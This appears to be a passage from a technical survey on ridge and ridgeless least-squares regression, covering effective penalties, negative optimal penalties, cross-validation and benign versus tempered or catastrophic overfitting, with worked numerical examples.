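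The slower rate probably comes from the method of proof, not the behaviour of the estimator. One can approximate the ridgeless risk by the risk at a small positive λ, with an error of order λ if no sample eigenvalue is too small. However, the error bound for the ridge variance grows like 1/(λ²√n) as λ falls. The two errors balance at λ = n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(−1/6), close to the proved rate. Hastie and colleagues say that n^(−1/7) is not optimal and that the central limit theorem suggests n^(−1/2).

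An additive error of this kind is also uninformative when the risk is close to zero, as it is when interpolation does little harm. Cheng and Montanari instead bound the ratio of the actual risk to the formula. Their results need no fixed ratio of p to n and allow infinitely many features, so a statistician with 1,000 observations and 50 features no longer has to decide whether to treat 50 as a constant or as a fixed fraction of n. According to Misiakiewicz and Saeed's summary of the results, the relative error for suitable positive penalties is of order 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias, ignoring logarithmic factors.

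Cheng and Montanari also use a small positive penalty λ to analyse the ridgeless case. They split the error into three parts: the error of the ridge formula at λ, the change in the actual risk between λ and zero, and the corresponding change in the formula. Their bound on the first part grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so they must choose λ carefully and control the other two. The result applies only when s_min is not too small compared with κ. They show that this holds with high probability if p/n stays away from 1, but their lower bound on s_min depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and can be very small.

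Even with a penalty, their theorems require the features to be well behaved enough that quadratic forms such as h_i stay near their means, and β to have little weight in the low-variance directions. Cheng and Montanari regard the condition on β as an artefact of the proof. Misiakiewicz and Saeed weaken both requirements, which lets them treat common kernels.

### The distribution of the ridgeless estimator

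The risk averages squared errors, so it does not determine how the coefficients themselves vary. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, show that the equivalent problem with penalty κ describes much more than the risk. When p exceeds n by a fixed proportion, the ridgeless estimator behaves like the ridge estimator in that problem, where the penalty is strictly positive even though the ridgeless estimator's own λ is zero.

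In the two-level example, suppose the ten strong directions share signal energy of 10σ² equally, so that each β_i is 0.316σ. In the equivalent problem, the estimate of each β_i is normal with mean 0.287σ and standard deviation 0.033σ. The mean is β_i multiplied by the shrinkage factor 10/11. The standard deviation is √(s_i(σ² + R)/n)/(s_i + κ), which includes interference from other directions as well as the original noise.

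The theorem covers every function of the coefficient vector that changes by no more than the distance the vector moves, such as the vector's length or its distance from β. With high probability, the function's value at the ridgeless estimate is close to its average in the equivalent problem. For Gaussian features, the probability of a discrepancy larger than ε is at most Cn exp(−nε⁴/C) for some constant C. This bound guarantees agreement to within roughly n^(−1/4), which is coarser than the random variation of a single coefficient, of order n^(−1/2). The theorem therefore describes the coefficients collectively and does not prove that each one follows the normal distribution in the example.

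The same bound holds simultaneously for all penalties from zero up to a constant. Han and Xu say the main difficulty was handling the singularity as λ falls to zero. Earlier researchers split the features into a leading group and a tail, and looked for conditions under which the tail contributes roughly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, as the added noise features do. Han and Xu observe that this approach gives risk bounds only up to unspecified constants, whereas κ gives the correct leading term.

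Their result also gives formulas for other measures of error, such as the sum of absolute errors in the coefficients. It implies that for most β, prediction error, coefficient error and error at the training inputs all have their minimum close to λ*, though they are different functions of λ. A penalty that cross-validation selects for prediction is then nearly optimal for the other two errors.

"Most β" here means all but an exponentially small fraction of the vectors in a ball. In high dimensions nearly all such vectors spread their length evenly over the directions, so this condition has much the same effect as the isotropic prior. A signal concentrated in the leading principal directions, like the favourable case in the two-level example, may be among those excluded. For Gaussian features the result on the estimator's distribution still applies to such a signal, but the conclusion about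 tuning may fail. For non-Gaussian features Han and Xu prove even the distributional result only for most β, with a much slower rate.

Han and Xu's proof does not rely on the closed form of the estimator, unlike the calculations with traces of inverses. They expect the approach to extend to other interpolators, including the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, which has no closed form.

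## When the best explicit penalty is positive, zero or negative

When p > n, the low-variance directions already shrink the coefficients at λ = 0, so choosing λ means adjusting that shrinkage up or down. The equation for the effective penalty κ makes this clear in the form

λ = κ(1 − df1/n).

In the ridgeless limit, λ is zero and df1 equals n. More shrinkage means a larger κ, which lowers df1 below n and requires a positive λ. Less shrinkage means a smaller κ, which raises df1 above n and requires a negative λ.

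In the two-level example, with 1,000 weak directions, the ridgeless κ is 1. Suppose σ² = 1 and all the signal lies in the ten strong directions.

| κ | λ | Risk at signal energy 100 | Risk at signal energy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.16 | 0.13 |

At κ = 1 the variance is 0.20 for both signals, but the bias is 0.99 for the strong signal (energy 100) and 0.01 for the weak one (energy 1). Less shrinkage is therefore better for the strong signal, and more is better for the weak one. The best λ is about −0.30 for the strong signal and about 1.3 for the weak one, and it changes sign at an energy of about 14.8.

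The best λ also depends on the number of weak directions. At energy 10, it is slightly positive with 1,000 weak directions. With 10,000, it is about −7.4, which cuts the risk from 2.7 to 0.77.

### What a negative penalty computes

The formula β̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y is also used for λ < 0. Along a sample direction with eigenvalue s, it multiplies the minimum-norm interpolator by s/(s + λ), which is greater than 1. For the single data point x = (2, 1) with y = 5, setting λ = −1 gives (2.5, 1.25), which predicts 6.25 at the training input and so overshoots the observed value of 5.

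When p > n and λ is negative, the ridge objective has no minimum, so this estimate cannot minimise it. Moving from an exact fit along the null space of X keeps the residuals at zero while λ‖b‖² falls without limit. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, prove that a unique minimiser exists exactly when λ is greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂, which is zero for p > n. Restricting the minimisation to the row space of X solves the problem. There the objective is strictly convex as long as λ > −s_min, where s_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂, and the formula gives the minimiser. As λ approaches −s_min, the estimate generally grows without limit.

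For large n and p, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* places the lower limit for λ at the point where df2 = n. The slope dλ/dκ = 1 − df2/n is zero there, so no admissible λ gives a smaller κ. In the two-level example, the limit is λ ≈ −0.49, where κ ≈ 0.23. An older, cruder limit is −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, or −0.47 here. For other spectra, the two limits can differ enough that the older one excludes the best penalty.

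When p > n, κ stays positive at every admissible λ, so the estimate still shrinks the true coefficients on average, even while it overshoots the training responses. When p < n, however, κ is zero at λ = 0 and a negative λ makes it negative, so the average coefficients are larger than the true ones. Both the bias and the variance formula then grow as λ falls, so a negative penalty is never best, as Wu and Xu prove. Kim and Oh's first experiment is consistent with this. With 12 features and a smallest sample eigenvalue of 0.021, all three negative penalties they tried had a higher test error than λ = 0.

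### What decides the sign

The risk formulas give a condition for the sign. Adding σ² to the excess risk gives the full test error,

(B + σ²)/(1 − df2/n),

where B is again the numerator of the bias formula. A larger κ raises B and lowers df2. Differentiating with respect to κ and using df1 = n, we find that the error at λ = 0 is rising, so that a slightly negative penalty is better, exactly when

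σ² < κ(n − df2)(A − A′).

Here A and A′ are weighted averages of the squared coefficients β_i². The weights in A′ are proportional to s_i/(s_i + κ)². Those in A have an extra factor s_i/(s_i + κ), so A gives relatively more weight to high-variance directions.

If β has no preferred direction, the β_i² are equal on average, so A = A′ and the condition fails whenever there is noise. As shown earlier, the best penalty is then γσ²/r², whatever the covariance. If all features have the same variance, A = A′ for every β, and the same conclusion follows. A negative penalty therefore needs both unequal variances and a signal related to them.

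Wu and Xu prove the general version under an ordering assumption. If the average squared coefficient rises with the eigenvalue s_i, any positive penalty increases the bias, and the best λ is negative when the noise is low enough. If the average squared coefficient falls with s_i, the best λ is positive even without noise, because the minimum-norm fit favours high-eigenvalue directions, where the coefficients are smaller on average. In their illustration, a quarter of the eigenvalues are 5 and the rest are 1, and the average squared coefficient is proportional to s_i^a. Without noise, the best λ has the opposite sign to a.

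For two-level spectra, they also give an explicit noise threshold below which the best λ is negative. When γ is large enough, this threshold grows with γ, so the best penalty can stay negative at a lower signal-to-noise ratio in more overparameterised problems.

Real coefficients are unlikely to follow a strict order. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* replaces the ordering with a weaker condition on Σ, β and the noise level. The condition must hold for every positive penalty, which also rules out a better minimum far from zero. In one of the paper's simulations, β is an equal mix of the highest- and lowest-variance directions, so no ordering holds. The best penalty at γ = 10 and σ² = 0.01 was still negative, and it was below the cruder lower limit.

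The results above concern prediction. For error in the coefficients, the same paper proves that the best penalty is positive when p > n, whatever the direction of β. In the two-level example at energy 100, raising λ from 0 to 0.88 reduces the squared coefficient error from 1.91 to 1.25 but nearly triples the prediction risk. The thousand weak coefficients are mostly noise, which adds a lot to the coefficient error but little to the prediction error because their features hardly vary.

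### Simulated and real data

Negative penalties had some precedent, but most of the recent theory responds to experiments by Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*. Below, their values of λ are divided by n.

| Data | n | p | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat liver toxicity, 50 random genes | 64 | 50 | Positive |
| Rat liver toxicity, all genes | 64 | 3,116 | Smallest positive value tried, for 5 of 10 responses |
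| Handwritten digits (MNIST), random Fourier features | 64 | 2,000 | About −1.25 |
| Simulation with one strong direction | 64 | 1,000 | About −2.3 |

In the liver data, the features are gene expression levels and the ten responses are clinical chemistry measurements. When all the genes were used, four of the other responses had their lowest cross-validated error at a larger penalty, but the error with a penalty near zero was almost as low. These runs tested only positive penalties, so they are evidence that a penalty can be useless, but not that a negative one helps.

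The digits experiment does test negative values. Kobak and colleagues predicted the digit from 0 to 9 as a number, using 2,000 random cosine and sine functions of the pixels. The figure of −1.25 is an average over the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest eigenvalue, s_min, exceeded about 1.56. In the other 20, the error peaked when λ was close to −s_min. Over all 100 sets, the average error fell steadily as λ decreased, but only until about λ = −0.55. Selecting sets by s_min is legitimate because a user can compute it before fitting, but the excluded sets show that a fixed negative penalty is risky when s_min varies between samples.

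In the simulation every feature has variance 1.1, every pair has covariance 0.1, and all the true coefficients are equal. At p = 1,000, Σ has one eigenvalue of 101 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, and β points along the leading direction. The signal energy is 10σ². Kobak and colleagues found that the best penalty became negative at around p = 600. The large-sample formulas reproduce their best penalty at p = 1,000 almost exactly. According to the same formulas, that penalty reduces the excess risk only from 0.257σ² to 0.243σ², or about 1 per cent of the total risk including irreducible noise.

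### A long, flat tail

Much larger gains are possible when the tail is very long and nearly flat. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, analyse k strong directions with variance s₁ and a tail of about p directions with a small variance s₀. The tail contributes approximately ps₀I to XXᵀ, with fluctuations of order s₀√(np). A negative penalty can cancel most of the constant part, but it must leave a margin larger than the fluctuations, or some eigenvalue of XXᵀ + nλI may come too close to zero. They therefore set

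nλ = −ps₀ + ξs₀√(np),

where ξ is larger than some constant. Up to constant factors, their bounds are as follows, where b² is the squared length of β in the strong directions.

| | Bias in the strong directions | Variance ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | b²s₀²p²/(s₁n²) | k/n + n/p |
| Negative λ | ξ²b²s₀²p/(s₁n) | k/n + 1/ξ² |

Choosing ξ² of order n/k keeps the variance at order k/n and reduces the bias by a factor of order kp/n². The negative penalty is therefore useful when p is much larger than n²/k and the noise is low enough for bias to dominate, although it does not recover signal in the tail. With ten strong directions and 100 observations, kp/n² is about 1 for a thousand weak directions and about 10 for ten thousand. This is consistent with the modest gain in the first case and the larger gain in the second.

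Tsigler and Bartlett also prove a lower bound on the ridgeless error, averaged over random signs of the coefficients. The lower bound is needed because two upper bounds alone could not show that one method is better. For suitable spectra, their upper bound on the error with negative λ is below this lower bound.

Their advice differs in the other cases. If the tail is large but not extremely large, a small positive penalty changes the bounds only by constant factors. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, for example exponentially, the tail supplies too little shrinkage and their bound requires a positive λ. They set λ to the (k + 1)th eigenvalue of Σ, which can be exponentially small.

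### Hidden variables behind the features

Aligned signals arise naturally when many features measure the same few quantities. In the latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues, x = Wz + u, where z holds d hidden variables, W is a p × d matrix and u is independent noise in each feature. β lies in the span of the columns of W, so the response depends on the hidden variables plus noise. Each new feature is another measurement of z, and the ridgeless error can keep falling as p grows, unlike in the model with uncorrelated features.

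The effect on λ is easiest to see when n and d stay fixed and p becomes very large. Suppose that the hidden variables and the feature noise all have variance 1, and that WᵀW = cpI for some constant c. Let Z be the n × d matrix of hidden variables in the sample. Then XXᵀ is close to p(cZZᵀ + I), and the prediction at a new input with hidden variables z₀ is close to

z₀ᵀZᵀ[ZZᵀ + ((1 + nλ/p)/c)I]⁻¹y.

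This is a ridge regression on the hidden variables. At λ = 0, the noise in the features acts as a penalty of 1/c. Because the hidden variables are uncorrelated, the best penalty on this scale is dσ²/‖θ‖², where θ denotes the coefficients on z. With d = 10, c = 0.05 and ‖θ‖² = 10σ², the penalty from the noise is 20 and the best penalty is 1, so any positive λ makes the prediction worse.

Hastie and colleagues found that the best penalty in this model tends to zero, but they considered only λ ≥ 0. The calculation suggests that the best penalty would be negative if negative values were allowed. If the noise is high enough that dσ²/‖θ‖² exceeds 1/c, the best penalty is positive again. Kobak and colleagues simulated the case of one hidden variable.

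### When the test data differ from the training data

If β has no preferred direction, the best penalty is still γσ²/r² when the test and training inputs have different covariances, because that penalty is best along every sample direction separately. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves this for finite n, with negative penalties allowed.

For a fixed β, the best λ can be negative even when the training features are uncorrelated, if the test inputs vary most in the directions where β is large. It can also be negative when p < n if the coefficients change between training and test. For example, if the test responses follow 2β instead of β, a negative penalty helps because it inflates the estimate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, removing some digits from the test set only lowered the best λ. It was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s,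 zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) also reports that the best penalty can be negative under such a shift.

### Choosing the penalty from data

Leave-one-out cross-validation does not require knowing β, Σ or σ², because it estimates the prediction error directly, and for ridge it takes only one matrix inverse per penalty. Let G = (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹. Inverting the matrix in blocks shows that the error in predicting yᵢ from the other observations, with nλ held fixed, is

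(Gy)ᵢ/Gᵢᵢ.

This works at λ = 0, where all the training residuals are zero and carry no information about λ. It also works for negative penalties. Removing an observation cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so a penalty that is admissible for the full sample remains admissible when an observation is left out. Most software searches only positive values. If the search selects the lowest value in its range, as it did for the liver data, that is a reason to extend the range.

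Criteria based on error at the training inputs are unsuitable for this purpose. Along a sample direction with eigenvalue s, the squared bias at the training inputs is proportional to λ²/(s + λ)² and the variance to s²/(s + λ)². Both increase as λ falls below zero, so this kind of error can never favour a negative penalty. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive a rule from it. Their best λ solves

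nλ = σ²/A″,

where A″ is an average of (vⱼᵀβ)² over the sample directions vⱼ, with weights proportional to dⱼ⁴/(dⱼ² + nλ)³. The right-hand side is positive whenever there is noise. They estimate β and σ² from preliminary ridge fits and solve the equation by repeated substitution.

For positive penalties, the rule performed well on new inputs. With 500 observations, 450 features, σ² = 1 and one of the two spectra tested, its median test error was about 1.23, compared with about 1.17 for the best penalty. Plugging the same estimates into γσ²/r² gave a median error of about 1.55, because the preliminary fit overestimated the length of β by a factor of more than five, which made the penalty far too small. The tests used random directions for β and kept p/n below 2, so they provide little evidence about problems where a negative penalty would be best.

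Kim and Oh also select the penalty with a criterion for error at the training inputs. Their "negative" values are reductions from a positive starting penalty, and the total stays above zero. They recommend such reductions when much of β lies in low-variance directions. This need not conflict with Wu and Xu's result, because Kim and Oh study when an existing penalty is too large, not whether the best total λ is below zero.

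Tuning can also select a very large penalty. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) proves that leave-one-out tuning is asymptotically optimal in its setting and concludes that the tuned high-dimensional model collapses to the historical average return. The best ridge estimate there therefore shrinks the coefficients almost to zero.

### Alternatives to a negative penalty

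A negative λ reduces the shrinkage of the strong directions but amplifies noise in the weak ones, especially where the sample eigenvalues are small. Other corrections avoid some of this amplification.

*Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) studies inflating the minimum-norm interpolator. In the two-level example at energy 100, the ridgeless fit keeps 10/11 of each strong coefficient, so multiplying the estimate by 1.1 removes this bias. The variance rises by 21 per cent, but the risk falls from 1.19 to 0.44, about half the risk under the best negative penalty. One factor is enough here because all the strong directions have the same variance. If their variances differed, then at κ = 1 those with variance 10 would need a factor of 1.1 and those with variance 2 would need 1.5.

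Wu and Xu instead change the shape of the penalty, replacing ‖b‖² with bᵀMb for a positive definite matrix M. When the penalty strength is also tuned, the best M in their setting is the inverse of the prior covariance of β, provided that this covariance has the same eigenvectors as Σ. In rescaled coordinates the signal then has no preferred direction, so a negative penalty has no further advantage. Because the covariance of β is usually unknown, they suggest substituting a power of Σ and choosing the exponent by cross-validation.

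Stopping gradient descent early on an objective with a negative penalty is another option. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) subtracts the tail's total variance divided by n, which is 1 in the two-level example and would be inadmissible for ridge, whose limit is −0.49. It is possible here because the iterates stay finite at any finite time. Gradient flow with λ = −1 multiplies the component of the minimum-norm interpolator along a sample direction by

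[s/(s − 1)] · [1 − exp(−t(s − 1))].

At t = 0.5, this is about 1.09 for a strong direction with s = 11 and about 0.28 to 0.72 for the weak sample directions. The method therefore inflates the strong directions and shrinks the noisy ones, which no single ridge penalty can do. For a spectrum with equally strong leading directions, the paper proves that the method's risk is at most of the order of the ratio of tail to leading variance, while the risk with an admissible negative ridge penalty is at least of the order of the square root of that ratio. For a ratio of 1 to 10,000, these orders are 0.0001 and 0.01.

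## When fitting noise exactly does little harm

In benign overfitting, the model fits noisy data exactly, yet its excess risk tends to zero as n grows. A positive penalty may still reduce the risk further. Conversely, overfitting may not be benign even when no positive penalty beats interpolation, because interpolation may still predict badly.

Ridgeless regression can have lower risk than ridge regression with any positive penalty, even if its excess risk does not vanish as n grows. Take the two-level example with 100 observations, ten strong directions and a thousand weak ones. When the strong directions carry signal energy of 100σ², the ridgeless excess risk is 1.19σ² and every positive penalty raises it. Multiplying n and both numbers of directions by the same factor, with the total signal energy fixed, leaves κ and the risk formulas unchanged, so the excess risk stays at 1.19σ² however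 large n becomes.

In the reverse case, β = 0 and the responses are pure noise. The excess risk is then all variance, which falls as the penalty grows and vanishes when the penalty is infinite, so any positive penalty is better than none. But if the ten strong directions stay fixed while n grows and the number of weak directions grows faster than n, the ridgeless variance also tends to zero, so the overfitting is benign.

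Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, study the gap between interpolation and tuned ridge directly. They define the cost of overfitting as the total test error of the ridgeless fit divided by that of the best ridge fit with λ ≥ 0. The total test error is (B + σ²)/(1 − df2/n), where B, the numerator of the bias formula, rises with κ. Any λ ≥ 0 gives a κ at least as large as the ridgeless one, so the best ridge error is at least B + σ² evaluated at λ = 0. Dividing gives

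cost of overfitting ≤ 1/(1 − df2/n), with df2 taken at λ = 0.

The bound does not depend on β, and it is exact when β = 0. In the two-level example it is 1.198. Even when fitting noise exactly does little harm, the model may have learned almost nothing. With signal energy of 10σ² in the weak directions, the test error is 11.10σ² for the ridgeless fit, about 10.99σ² with the best positive penalty, and 11σ² for predicting zero.

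### Effective ranks and the critical index

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which covariances make the variance small. With the eigenvalues of Σ in decreasing order, they define two effective ranks for the tail beyond the k-th direction:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)/s_{k+1},

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)²/Σ_{i>k} s_i².

Both r_k and R_k equal m if the tail has m directions with the same variance, and both are smaller than m if the variances differ. For example, a tail with one direction of variance 1 and a hundred of variance 0.01 has r_k = 2 and R_k ≈ 4, although it contains 101 directions. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

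The critical index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b > 1 is a constant that depends only on the distribution of the features. It separates the strong directions from the weak ones. The theorem assumes features of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If k* is below a certain constant fraction of n, the variance is

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

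up to constant factors, with matching upper and lower bounds. If k* is larger, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², so the overfitting is not benign. The result holds for finite n and for any number of features, including infinitely many.

The two terms come from the two groups of directions. Let S be the sum of s_i over i > k*. The weak directions add to XXᵀ a matrix whose diagonal entries average S. The condition r_{k*} ≥ bn makes S large compared with n·s_{k*+1}, which keeps all the eigenvalues of this matrix within constant factors of S. The hidden penalty nλ is therefore roughly S.

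The variance along the strong directions is large relative to this penalty, so the model estimates their coefficients about as well as least squares would. Each coefficient adds about σ²/n to the error, for a total of about σ²k*/n.

For a weak direction i, the noise ε produces a coefficient of roughly √s_i w_iᵀε/S, where w_i is that direction's standardised column of X. The variance of this coefficient is about nσ²s_i/S². Its effect on predictions is s_i times that, and summing over the tail gives

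nσ² Σ_{i>k*} s_i²/S² = σ²n/R_{k*}.

The weak directions thus absorb the noise in the same way as artificially added noise features do.

In the two-level example, take b = 2. The rank r_k falls from 20 at k = 0 to 11 at k = 9, then jumps to 1,000 at k = 10, so k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 1,000. The theorem's expression is

σ²(10/100 + 100/1,000) = 0.2σ²,

against 0.198σ² from the exact large-sample formula. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the theorem fixes the variance only up to constants. With 300 weak directions the expression gives 0.43σ² against 0.58σ², and with 10,000 it gives 0.11σ² against 0.03σ².

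### Bounds for the signal and for ridge

Bartlett and colleagues' bound on the bias is much cruder. Apart from constants and a term for the failure probability, it is ‖β‖²s₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ < n. If the ten strong directions share signal energy of 10σ² equally, this expression equals 4.5σ², while the bias is 0.099σ².

Tsigler and Bartlett sharpened the bias bound and extended the theory to ridge. They combine the explicit penalty with the one from the tail:

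λ̃ = λ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k*} s_i.

Here k* is the smallest k for which λ + (1/n)Σ_{i>k} s_i is at least a constant times s_{k+1}, so a larger penalty can move directions from the strong group to the weak one. If k* is at most a constant fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/c) for some constant c, the excess risk is at most a constant times

λ̃² Σ_{i≤k*} β_i²/s_i + Σ_{i>k*} s_iβ_i² + (σ²/n)[k* + λ̃⁻² Σ_{i>k*} s_i²].

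The first term is the bias from shrinking the strong coefficients. The second is the entire signal energy of the weak directions, which the model hardly learns. The third is the variance, which reduces to Bartlett and colleagues' expression at λ = 0. A lower bound of the same form, with the variance term capped at σ², holds on average when the coefficients have random signs. In the example, λ̃ is 1 and the first term is 0.1σ², very close to the exact bias.

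This λ̃ approximates κ. In the equation κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ), a direction with s_i much smaller than κ contributes about s_i/n, and one with s_i much larger contributes about κ/n. With k strong directions this gives

κ ≈ [λ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} s_i]/(1 − k/n),

which is close to λ̃ when k is small compared with n. At λ = 0, Zhou and colleagues prove that for any k < n

(1 − n/R_k)·S_k/n ≤ κ < (S_k/n)/(1 − k/n),

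where S_k is the sum of s_i over i > k. In the example, this puts κ between 0.90 and 1.11, and its exact value is 1. The two limits come together as k/n and n/R_k shrink, which are also the conditions for a small variance. Outside that regime λ̃ gives only the order of magnitude, and predicting how much harm interpolation does requires κ itself.

### Power laws: moderate harm that does not fade

Suppose there are infinitely many features with s_i = i^(−a) for some a > 1. Replacing the sum by an integral gives df1 ≈ Cκ^(−1/a), where C depends only on a. The second measure, df2, follows without another integral. Let f_i = s_i/(s_i + κ), so that df1 is the sum of the f_i and df2 the sum of their squares. Since κ·df_i/dκ = −f_i(1 − f_i), where df_i/dκ is the derivative of f_i,

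df1 − df2 = −κ·d(df1)/dκ.

For a power of κ with exponent −1/a, the right-hand side is df1/a. At λ = 0, df1 equals n, and therefore

df2/n → 1 − 1/a.

The variance is σ²(df2/n)/(1 − df2/n), which tends to (a − 1)σ². The bias vanishes if β has finite length, because B is at most κ‖β‖²/4 and κ shrinks like n^(−a). The bound on B holds because κs_i/(s_i + κ)² is at most 1/4. The total test error therefore tends to aσ². Interpolation adds 10 per cent to the unavoidable error when a = 1.1 and doubles that error when a = 2, however many observations there are.

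In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues derived this limit by cancelling complicated terms and suspected that a simpler derivation existed. In their simulations with Gaussian features and exact power-law spectra, the test error at n = 1,024 closely followed aσ².

A small penalty removes most of the excess error. For a = 2 and n = 1,000, setting λ = 0.001 cuts the variance from about σ² to about 0.024σ² and leaves a bias of at most about 0.0003‖β‖². So for power laws, interpolation remains harmful asymptotically and performs worse than tuned ridge.

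### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the limit of their excess risk as n grows. A method is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is positive but finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. Regression without a ridge penalty is tempered when the spectrum follows a power law.

Overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues decay exponentially, s_i = e^(−i). Here df1 grows like log(1/κ), and the same identity gives df1 − df2 ≈ 1. With df1 = n, the variance formula gives about (n − 1)σ², so more data makes the predictions steadily worse. Because r_k never exceeds a small constant, the tail can't spread the noise over many directions.

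For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, Zhou and colleagues show that the limit of k/r_k decides the class.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of k/r_k | Ridgeless variance for large n | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵇ i), b > 1 | 0 | of order σ²/log n | Benign |
| i^(−a), a > 1 | a − 1 | (a − 1)σ² | Tempered |
| e^(−i) | ∞ | about nσ² | Catastrophic |

In kernel regression with d-dimensional inputs, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel decay like i^(−(d+1)/d), so a = 1 + 1/d and the limiting excess risk is σ²/d. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay faster than any power of i, so its overfitting is catastrophic without a penalty. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel whose overfitting is benign in a fixed dimension.

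### How special benign spectra are

The signal and the noise place opposing requirements on the tail. For the fitted noise to have little effect on predictions, the tail needs many weak directions of similar variance, so R_{k*} must be much larger than n. For the signal to be shrunk only slightly, the total variance must be small, so r₀ must be much smaller than n when s₁ is fixed. Uncorrelated features with equal variances cannot satisfy both requirements, because r₀ and R₀ both equal p.

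If the spectrum stays fixed as n grows, very few decay rates allow benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues prove that eigenvalues proportional to i^(−a) log^(−b)(i + 1) are benign only if a = 1 and b > 1, which is barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) likewise notes that benign overfitting requires slower decay than i^(−1−ε) for every ε > 0. Even then, the error can fall slowly, since a variance of order σ²/log n only halves when n goes from a thousand to a million.

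Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of features is finite and grows faster than n. The table extends the two-level example this way. The ten strong directions and their signal energy of 10σ² stay the same, and the weak directions always have a total variance of 100.

| n | Weak directions | Variance of each | κ | Excess risk ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.297 |
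| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Adding a flat tail can make overfitting benign even when the original eigenvalues decay exponentially. Bartlett and colleagues add the same small variance to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it were exponentially small, the number of original eigenvalues above the flat tail would be proportional to n, and k*/n would not vanish.

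These conditions describe a fairly plausible dataset, with a few informative directions and very many others of small, nearly equal variance. They also require nearly all the signal to lie in the informative directions, and one cannot tell whether it does from the number of parameters or the training error.

### Interpolators with other norms

Other optimisers can lead to interpolators that minimise a non-Euclidean norm. In some settings, for example, Adam selects the interpolator whose largest absolute coefficient is as small as possible. For q ≥ 1, the ℓ_q norm of a coefficient vector b is (Σ_i |b_i|^q)^(1/q), which is the Euclidean norm at q = 2 and tends to the largest absolute coefficient as q → ∞. Most earlier results on these interpolators required Gaussian features.

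Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that benign overfitting can occur for every q > 1 when the features are independent with sub-Gaussian tails. Split X into strong columns X_s and weak columns X_w, and let z = y − X_s b_s be the residual that the strong coefficients b_s leave. By convex duality, the smallest ℓ_q norm of weak coefficients that fit z equals the largest value of zᵀa over vectors a for which X_wᵀa has ℓ_{q′} norm at most 1, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. With enough weak features, that norm is nearly a constant multiple of the Euclidean length of a. The cost of fitting z is then nearly proportional to ‖z‖, whatever q is, so the interpolator chooses its strong coefficients approximately by least squares. For q = 2, the squared norm to minimise becomes

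‖b_s‖² + ‖y − X_s b_s‖²/S,

which is the ridge objective for the strong features with nλ = S.

For k strong features and m weak ones of variance s₀, their main conditions are

s₀ m^(2/q′) k^(max(2/q − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q′, 1)),

where ≪ means that the ratio tends to zero, apart from logarithmic factors. At q = 2 this is s₀m ≪ n ≪ m, in agreement with the Euclidean theory. At q = 1.5, m must grow faster than n^1.5, and the requirement becomes steadily more severe as q approaches 1.

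At q = 1 the outcome depends on the distribution of the features. The ℓ_{q′} norm of X_wᵀa is then its largest absolute entry. For random-sign features, equal to +1 or −1, this is exactly 1 if a = (1, 0, …, 0), but about √(2 log m) if a has the same length spread evenly over its entries, so the norm needed to fit z is no longer close to Euclidean. Barzilai and Shamir prove that with scaled random-sign features and suitable noise, the excess risk is at least of order σ² log n with constant probability. With Gaussian features both choices of a give about √(2 log m), and the ℓ₁ interpolator can be benign. In *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, Kur and Pathak (2026) recount that researchers had conjectured the opposite until 2022, when Wang and colleagues found an error of about σ²/log(p/n) for sparse β. Kur and Pathak recover this rate by a geometric argument.

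Norms with q < 2 can also make interpolation benign, even when the eigenvalues do not decay. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, point out that the Euclidean interpolator needs eigenvalue decay because it cannot use structure such as sparsity. They prove sharp error bounds for uncorrelated sub-Gaussian features and q between 1 + C/log p and 2, where C is a constant.

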